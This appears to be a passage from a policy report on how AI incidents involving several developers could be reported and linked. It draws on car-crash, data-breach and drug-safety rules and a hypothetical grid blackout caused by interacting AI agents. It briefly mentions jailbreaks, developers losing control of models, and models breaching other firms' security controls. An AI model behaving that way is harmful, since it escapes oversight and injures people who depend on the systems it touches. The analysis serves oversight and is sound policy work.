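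Until June 2025, NHTSA's *Second Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2023) required a company to report a crash even if another company had already reported it. *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*, a summary by the law firm Sidley, gives the example of a crash involving a driving system made by one company and a vehicle made by another.

The form also had a field for any other company that had reported the crash or should be expected to, according to NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* (2025). The agency could therefore learn from one company's report that another company's was missing.

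NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) ended most double reporting from 16 June 2025. If several companies are responsible for a vehicle or its equipment, only one has to report, unless another has "materially different information". Each must either report or make sure that another company has. If nobody reports, each has broken the order and can be fined up to $27,874 per violation per day.

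The new rule clearly covers a carmaker and its software supplier, but it is less clear whether it covers a collision between two companies' automated cars, because the order refers to shared responsibility for "a vehicle". NHTSA's web page *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* describes the rule more broadly, as generally requiring one report when a crash involves more than one reporting company. Both companies would probably still have to report a collision between their cars, because each has data from its own car that the other lacks.

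A car can be "involved" in a crash without touching anything if its braking or steering contributed to another vehicle's collision, or if someone alleges that it did. Companies must also report on the basis of an allegation, such as one in a newspaper or a lawsuit, without waiting to verify it. These rules would suit incidents in which AI agents cause harm by reacting to each other, because the rules cover contributions from vehicles other than the one that crashed.

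The 2025 order no longer mentions the field for other companies. Instead, the agency encourages a company that knows of another report on the same crash to include that report's number in its written account.

NHTSA also does some of the matching itself. Each report keeps the same number when the company updates it, so an update doesn't look like a new crash. The agency then adds a "Same Incident ID" to reports about the same crash. This ID can be missing or wrong if a company leaves out the vehicle identification number or gets it wrong.

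The agency publishes the reports every month, without the exact day of the crash or the full vehicle identification number. Outsiders can still use the incident ID to match reports of the same crash, which would be hard to do from the other published details. California's yearly summary of AI incidents doesn't have to include a similar ID.

NHTSA warns that it may count a crash twice if it lacks the information to match the reports, but it publishes no estimate of how often this happens. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) estimates about 9,574 submissions a year. Its breakdown implies that 445 of these will be updates, but it doesn't show how many of the rest will describe a crash that another company also reported.

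The main argument for the 2025 change is that it saves work. NHTSA estimates that a report takes two hours, and that all its changes together cut the yearly burden from 31,319 hours to 19,208. But a second report could reveal a mistake or omission in the first, and capture-recapture estimates of unreported crashes need some overlap between companies' reports. In May 2026, the agency decided to keep the order as it is for now, and plans to make it a permanent regulation.

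### Data breaches

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) distinguishes controllers, which decide why and how to use personal data, from processors, which handle the data on a controller's behalf. Under Article 33, a controller that discovers a breach has 72 hours to notify the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. A processor must tell the controller without undue delay but doesn't have to notify the regulator.

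Companies that decide together how to use data are joint controllers, and Article 26 of the GDPR requires them to agree on who is responsible for what. The European Data Protection Board, which represents the national regulators, recommends that they also agree on who takes the lead on reporting breaches. For example, a hotel chain and a travel agency with a shared booking site could agree that the agency will notify the regulator.

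This works only for companies that know they share responsibility. Otherwise, each controller has to notify the regulator about its own data, so a breach at one processor can lead to many reports. The UK has rules that closely follow the GDPR. After hackers broke into the outsourcing company Capita in 2023, the Guardian reported that about 90 organisations had notified the UK regulator, so a count of notifications would have recorded one attack as about 90 breaches.

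Article 33 of the GDPR requires a notification to describe the breach, its likely consequences and the approximate number of people affected. It doesn't require the names of other companies involved or a reference to their notifications, and the GDPR provides no shared incident number. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a single portal for reporting incidents under several EU laws, including the GDPR. The portal could put related reports in one place, but someone would still have to match them.

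### Is it better to have one report or several?

Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, reviewed nine safety-critical industries in the US, including nuclear power, dams, pesticides and healthcare. They favour collecting reports from several kinds of people and organisations when no single one has all the information about an incident, a situation they expect to be common with AI.

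Pesticides pass through many hands and can harm people far from the factory, so farm workers, poison control centres, doctors, laboratories and state governments all help to report or share information.

A second report can also be useful when the authority already knows about the event. Wei and Heim cite a study of aircraft collisions with wildlife, in which one group of aviation employees added information to 7% of the reports that other sources had also submitted.

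The retailer or service provider often hears about a problem before the manufacturer does. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of consumers who reported a faulty product told the retailer or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and 10% told a government agency. In the grid case, the operator would likewise call firm S.

But adding more reporting systems can make the record harder to use. In US cybersecurity, 22 federal agencies have at least 45 reporting requirements, some of which overlap. By contrast, people can report an oil spill or a railway accident once to the US Coast Guard's National Response Center, which forwards the report to the right agencies.

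Companies can also misuse rules that excuse some of them from reporting. Wei and Heim describe state laws that exempted breaches of encrypted data. Companies used the exemption even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. A company might similarly use NHTSA's one-report rule to avoid reporting, by deciding that its own information isn't "materially different".

It is also hard for one system to both help companies learn from accidents and punish companies for them. Wei and Heim found few systems that try to do both, because people are less willing to share information that might lead to a fine. When an event involves several makers, each also has a reason to blame the others in its report. Wei and Heim's review doesn't weigh the overall costs and benefits of reporting AI incidents, and its lessons come mainly from US agencies.

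### Which features would work for AI models?

The roles used in drug reports would also work for AI incidents. In the grid case, A could mark the dispatch and bidding agents as interacting and the alarm summariser as suspect, without having to show that either agent had malfunctioned. Naming the products would be harder. A could name the battery trader but not the model behind the bidding agent, whereas a doctor can read the names of both drugs on their boxes.

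The device makers' rule on cases of doubt doesn't depend on a physical product either. The EU's Code of Practice already has a similar rule, but SB 53 doesn't.

Agreements on who will report are more limited. A and firm S could add a clause about incidents to their contract, much as joint controllers do. A and B have no contract and may not know of each other until after the blackout, so they can't agree in advance.

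A shared incident number could work for AI too, but officials need a way to tell that two reports describe the same incident. Medicines regulators start with one patient, and car regulators with a vehicle, a time and a place. Reports about the blackout would be fairly easy to match because it has a time and a substation, but reports about agents that raise prices across a country, or attack hundreds of websites over several weeks, would be much harder.

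AI regulators probably don't need software to match duplicate reports yet. EudraVigilance receives more than a million reports a year, whereas the few developers of frontier models may file so few that one official could read them all. Regulators would also have too few known duplicates to train or test a statistical method.

Another advantage of physical products is that they usually survive the accident. A hospital can keep a faulty pump, and investigators can examine a wrecked car. An AI developer may have deleted the logs or replaced the model by the time anyone asks to examine them.

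Developers can identify an exact copy of a model by its hash, a short code computed from the weights that works rather like a serial number. But changing even one weight changes the hash, so the hash of firm S's merged model would not match the hash of C's model or D's.

C and D, which have no logs to search, also resemble carmakers whose vehicles send no data back. NHTSA notes that such a carmaker may not hear of a crash unless the owner contacts it, so it may report fewer crashes than a competitor with better data, even if its cars are no safer.

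## Which changes would get these incidents recorded?

In the grid case, the most useful change would be to require the firms that build and run AI systems to report incidents and name the models in those systems. Firm S and the battery trader together know of all four developers, while each developer knows at most its own part. Most published proposals for AI would instead make more kinds of events reportable or let more people report them, and few address events that involve several developers.

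The table shows whose part in the blackout an authority would learn about under six possible rules. It assumes that firm S has called A, but nobody has contacted B, C or D.

| Rule | A's model | B's model | The model merged from C's and D's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every developer involved reports under a shared event number | Yes | Only if someone passes the number to B | Only if A knows about it and mentions it |
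| One lead developer reports for all | Yes | Only as an unknown bidding agent | Only if A knows about it and mentions it |
| The firm that builds or runs a system reports and names its models | Yes, from firm S | Yes, if the trader also reports | Yes, from firm S |
| A developer that learns of an incident alerts the others | Yes | Yes, if the alert reaches B and B finds the trader's traffic | Only if firm S has told A about the merge |
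| The authority connects the reports | Yes | Yes, if officials question the trader | Yes, if officials question firm S |
| Outsiders may report | Yes | Only if the outsider works for the trader or its supplier | Only if the outsider works for firm S |

### A shared number or a lead reporter

With a shared number, A would report the blackout and the AI Office would assign it a number. A would pass the number to firm S, firm S to the trader, and the trader to B, which would include it in its own report. Officials could then link the two reports without comparing dates and substations.

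Nobody appears to have proposed this for AI developers. The idea is extrapolated from the ID numbers that US regulators assign to car crashes. The closest equivalent in AI is a reporting template by Sidhu and colleagues, in which the authority assigns an ID to an initial report. But that ID links only a single reporter's initial, follow-up and final reports.

A number requires almost no effort, but it has to pass through three companies, any of which could withhold it. If A and B both reported before learning of each other, the event would have two numbers, and officials would still have to notice that both reports described the same event. B might also hesitate to quote A's number, because doing so ties B to the injuries.

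Software companies already identify security flaws by shared CVE numbers. OpenAI's policy on assigning these numbers excludes problems with a model's behaviour, such as hallucinations and jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). It would presumably also exclude a case where two agents drive each other's prices up and down.

Having one developer report for all of them is also an inference, drawn from the one-report rule for US car crashes. It would save work and produce one record per event. But A would need B's logs to write a full account, and B has good reasons to refuse, since the logs may contain trade secrets and A could use them to blame B's model. If A wrote the report alone, it might tell the AI Office that its dispatch agent worked properly and B's bidding agent behaved erratically, and B would have no duty to correct the report. There are so few frontier developers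 that saving one of them a report doesn't justify losing the second account.

### Reports from the firms that build and run systems

Published proposals come closer to this rule. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* (2026) sets out ideas from a closed meeting of 36 experts in London in December 2025. It recommends that governments specify minimum duties, including duties on incident response, for developers, companies that integrate their models, and deployers. The ideas had notable support at the meeting but not consensus.

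Such a report could follow the template by Sidhu and colleagues, in which the reporter fills in a section for each system that may have contributed. Each section gives the model's name and version, the system's role in the incident and any interaction with other systems. Firm S would fill in one section for the dispatch agent, naming A's model, and another for the summariser, naming C's and D's. It would describe the bidding agent as an outside system, and the trader would name B's model in its own report.

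The template would also make it a little harder to blame someone else. Reporters using it describe what the system observably did and put any causal explanation in a separate part. Firm S would have to state how often its agent switched the load before it could say that the bidding agent had triggered the switching.

Sidhu and colleagues leave open how much a report should contain about each of several interacting systems and how to record what each one contributed. They also ask what reports are for, which incidents should be mandatory to report, what to require at each stage, and how to balance tick boxes against free text. The purpose matters most in the grid case. A list of models is enough if the report only has to identify whom officials should question, but firm S can't explain the blackout without the trader's records.

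The main drawback is the large number of reporters. A handful of companies train frontier models, but many thousands build products on them, and a small software firm may have nobody who can judge whether an agent caused an accident. Firm S also has more to lose than A, because it might lose its only large customer if it files a report. That gives it a strong incentive to fix the software and say nothing.

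Contracts are another obstacle because, according to The Future Society, their confidentiality clauses typically stop companies in a supply chain from seeing each other's data, so each can plausibly claim that the harm began elsewhere. The group suggests that governments consider strict liability for some serious incidents, so that victims wouldn't have to prove fault. Developers would then gain less by arguing about whose model was at fault, but a developer that nobody had connected with an incident would have more reason not to disclose its involvement.

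In the EU, the postponed rules for high-risk systems will introduce part of this duty, and the Commission could add a field for the underlying model to its draft form. California would have to extend SB 53 to a new group of companies. An easier step, again an inference, would be for A to require its business customers to tell it about serious incidents. This would need no legislation, and firm S would have to tell A about the incident rather than doing so out of goodwill.

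The grid operator could also notify firm S and the authority at the same time. Under the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, a deployer informs the provider first. Notifying both at once would keep a reluctant firm S from delaying the report, but officials would receive more false alarms because nobody would have checked the software yet. The operator's report still wouldn't reveal B's involvement, since the operator knows nothing about the trader's agent.

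### Warning the other developers

Developers could stop an ongoing incident by warning each other, whereas a report to an authority may be too slow. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, surveyed forty laws and other instruments on AI and found that none fully explains how to coordinate a shutdown. Yet control of agents is often divided among several companies, so stopping one agent may leave the harmful activity running elsewhere.

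*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) argues that developers should share information about risks with one another to improve their safety practices. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, recommends that regulators ensure lessons from incidents reach the whole industry. Both are about learning from incidents in general, so a duty to contact the developer whose model is involved is an inference from them.

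Software security has a similar custom. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* explains how the company tells other firms about flaws in their software, and when it may go public instead, for example if someone is already exploiting the flaw or the firm doesn't respond. Software usually carries its maker's name, but the bidding agent's messages don't identify B, so A would have to notify every developer. The notice would give the time, the region and a description of the price swings, and ask each developer to check its own customers.

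A channel for such a notice exists. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information, which Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes. It covers three kinds of information:

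- vulnerabilities and flaws in models, such as jailbreaks;
- threats, such as attempts to steal or manipulate a model;
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons, hacking or autonomous action.

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reports that members have exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. It gives no example of two members working out together what happened in an incident that involved both of them.

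The agreement doesn't clearly cover the blackout. A could call the price loop a flaw in its model, but nobody attacked anything and neither agent had a dangerous ability. The agreement also limits recipients to nine uses of the information. These include preparing plans for future incidents, but none expressly includes reporting a current one to an authority. If B isn't one of the six members, it wouldn't receive the notice, although the Forum plans to try sharing with other frontier companies.

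The Forum also warns against letting shared information trigger reporting duties, because companies would then share less. This conflicts with the EU's Code, under which B's deadline starts if A's notice gives B good reason to suspect that its own model contributed to the blackout. Exempting B would keep companies sharing warnings but leave B's role out of the official record. The Forum's argument is reasonable for a newly discovered jailbreak, but less so once people have been hurt.

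Another worry is that rivals can break competition law by exchanging information about customers or prices. The Future Society suggests that governments create antitrust safe harbours so companies can share incident details without that risk, and names the Forum as a possible example. A's notice could leave out firm S's name and the prices its agent offered, so the legal risk is probably small. But A's lawyers might still not approve the notice before the loop overheats a substation.

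Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said in September that the company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three plan a standards body without government oversight and hope to launch it by early 2027. The body could draw up a common form for incident notices, though no plan to do so is public.

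### Helping the authority connect the reports

The AI Office could do much of this under existing law by tracing the incident from A's report to the trader and then to B. Rival companies wouldn't have to share information with each other, which avoids most of the antitrust and trade-secret problems. But this approach takes staff, and it fails if nobody reports the incident.

Several proposals would make the official's job easier. GovAI recommends more reliable attribution of agents and rules on what data developers must preserve. If the bidding agent's messages had identified its model, A could have named B in its initial report. The trader might object that competitors would learn whose model it uses. An identifier that only an authority could read would meet that objection, though this is an inference, not one of GovAI's recommendations.

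If B normally deletes traffic after 30 days, preservation rules would need to make it keep ordinary traffic for longer, perhaps six months, which would somewhat reduce its customers' privacy. An order to keep the records of a known incident wouldn't help, because B doesn't know there has been one.

Perez proposes giving supervisory authorities and independent evaluators enforceable access to the evidence they need to decide whether to stop a system. With similar powers after an accident, they could compare the trader's records with firm S's and reconstruct the loop. GovAI wants independent investigations of incidents that are serious enough, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has proposed a dedicated agency to run them. A and B each have a reason to blame the other's model, and an independent investigator would have less reason to take a side. But investigations are expensive,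 and an agency might not open one for an accident with two injuries.

GovAI also suggests trying safe harbours for companies that report early and candidly. A developer might then admit that its agent reacted too fast, because it wouldn't fear that a regulator would use the admission to fine it. The protection would have to be narrow so that a company couldn't escape a penalty by reporting a failure it had knowingly ignored.

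None of these changes would link a report made under the EU AI Act to one made under SB 53. The Future Society argues for cross-border infrastructure because a model developed in one country can run on servers in another and cause harm in a third. Most participants at its meeting favoured common definitions and reporting standards, partly so that companies couldn't choose the laxest jurisdiction. Others doubted that countries with different institutions and attitudes to risk would agree on them.

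It recommends only secure channels between national systems, which can remain different. That is more realistic than a shared law, and it would let the AI Office send A's account to Cal OES. But Cal OES may have nothing to send back, because the blackout probably isn't a critical safety incident under California law. Connecting the two authorities would let them combine existing reports, but it wouldn't make either law require more reports.

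### Outsiders and whistleblowers

If no company reports an incident, only an outsider or a whistleblower can get it recorded. Fernández Ashman and colleagues criticised the draft guidance for lacking a channel for such reports. They want the European Commission to create a confidential one and to explain how its own whistleblower tool relates to incident reporting under the Act. CSET proposes a reporting system for the public alongside mandatory and voluntary reporting by companies.

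An engineer at firm S could then tell the AI Office that the firm had fixed the switching problem without calling A. The Future Society recommends voiding non-disclosure agreements when a company uses them to prevent such reports. That would remove the legal threat, but if only three engineers at firm S know about the problem, the firm would soon work out who sent an anonymous report.

Outsiders' reports would vary widely in quality. A resident without power could report the outage but not the AI's role in it, and a competitor could use the channel to blame B's model. An authority would do best to treat these reports as leads and count an incident only after checking it. Cal OES already accepts reports from the public, so California could start by requiring the agency to review them and contact any developer they name. The suggestion to contact developers is also an inference.

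### Near misses and harms that add up

Changing who reports has no effect if the event isn't reportable. Suppose the grid operator's staff had noticed the switching and turned off the dispatch agent a minute before the equipment failed. Nobody would have been hurt, and neither law would have required a report, even though the same two agents could have caused a blackout the following week.

GovAI wants mandatory reporting to include near misses, as well as incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. The Frontier Model Forum argues that broad definitions would produce so many reports that officials would miss the serious ones. It also argues that voluntary sharing suits near misses better, and The Future Society likewise prefers voluntary channels for them.

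In the grid case, requiring A and B to report near misses would achieve little, because each would have seen only sensible answers to ordinary prompts. The grid operator would have seen the near miss, so a voluntary reporting channel would have to accept reports from the operator as well as from developers.

Fernández Ashman and colleagues also ask the Commission to include cumulative, systemic and non-physical harms from multiple occurrences. A later memo, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance*, argues more generally that current frameworks aren't equipped for risks that arise between different actors' agents. For example, if agents from several companies each raised electricity bills by a few euros, each company might have no serious incident to report.

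Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, offer a way to assess small incidents together. Their framework is for deciding which incidents need an international response, and it has eight criteria:

1. AI helped to cause the incident.
2. The incident is within scope, which may exclude military uses, for example.
3. It needs immediate escalation even before any harm, because a model has helped with a weapon of mass destruction, someone has taken a model's weights or a developer has lost control.
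4. It shares a root cause with earlier incidents within a set period, in which case officials assess them as one cluster.
5. It has caused a recognised kind of harm, and the harm is severe or catastrophic.
6. Containing it requires international coordination.
7. It has done permanent damage in one country that affects others.
8. It was a near miss that revealed a danger to other systems or countries.

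Gomez and colleagues applied the criteria, which have three possible results, to ten incidents. Five led to escalation, two to an alert and three to no international action. One alert concerned an exposed database on a platform for AI agents, where the harm was limited but could have become severe.

The blackout would probably lead to no action, because firm S could end it by changing its own software. It might lead to an alert if officials thought the same loop could start in other countries. If the loop started in three of them, the fourth criterion would let officials treat the three blackouts as one cluster. EU rules on cyber incidents in finance already require banks to combine related incidents this way.

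Clustering, however, groups different events with the same cause, while the main difficulty in the grid case is recognising that different reports describe the same event. Searching for common causes could even make A's and B's reports harder to match, because each would describe a different fault. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that no criterion works if nobody holds the data it needs. They started from incidents already on record, so their test provides little evidence about the ones nobody reports.

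### OpenAI's proposals

In August 2026, OpenAI became the first major developer to ask for changes to SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. It wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents, defined as conduct that could get past another company's security controls and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

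The proposal closely fits the Hugging Face breach but hardly applies to the grid case, because the dispatch and bidding agents were already in commercial use, broke through no security controls and took no confidential information. Even for a break-in, the proposal as reported has no rule on who would report it when two developers' models are involved.

Critics suspected that OpenAI also had commercial motives. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Darren Kimura, chief executive of an AI control company, who said the extra costs could create a regulatory "moat" around established firms, though he added that the protections might be necessary. OpenAI had made a similar argument about costs when it opposed state rules a year earlier, telling Newsom that large firms could absorb compliance costs but "early-stage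 teams often cannot".

The objection is partly valid for continuous monitoring, which needs staff and computing power. It is weaker for incident reports, because SB 53's reports are short and few companies that train models above its threshold can be small. Requiring every software firm to report would burden small companies more, so such a rule would need a short form and a high threshold for harm.

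OpenAI has also changed its own practice. After the German wiki case, it said that neither it nor the AI community had a clear standard for reporting misalignment, meaning model behaviour that the developer didn't intend. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that the company had already signed the EU's Code, which sets deadlines. But reports under the Code go to the AI Office in confidence, so a promise to inform the public goes further than the Code.

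OpenAI published the framework on 16 September with six new cases. Any employee can flag a case for review, and anyone overruled can appeal to senior leadership, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). OpenAI aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within twelve. It also wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers, researchers and regulators.

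Complex cases that involve third parties generally go on a slower track, and Fried and Sabin give no deadline for it. An incident that also involves another developer would almost always go on this track. OpenAI may issue an early notice before it finishes investigating, and in the grid case B could first learn from that notice that there is something to look for.
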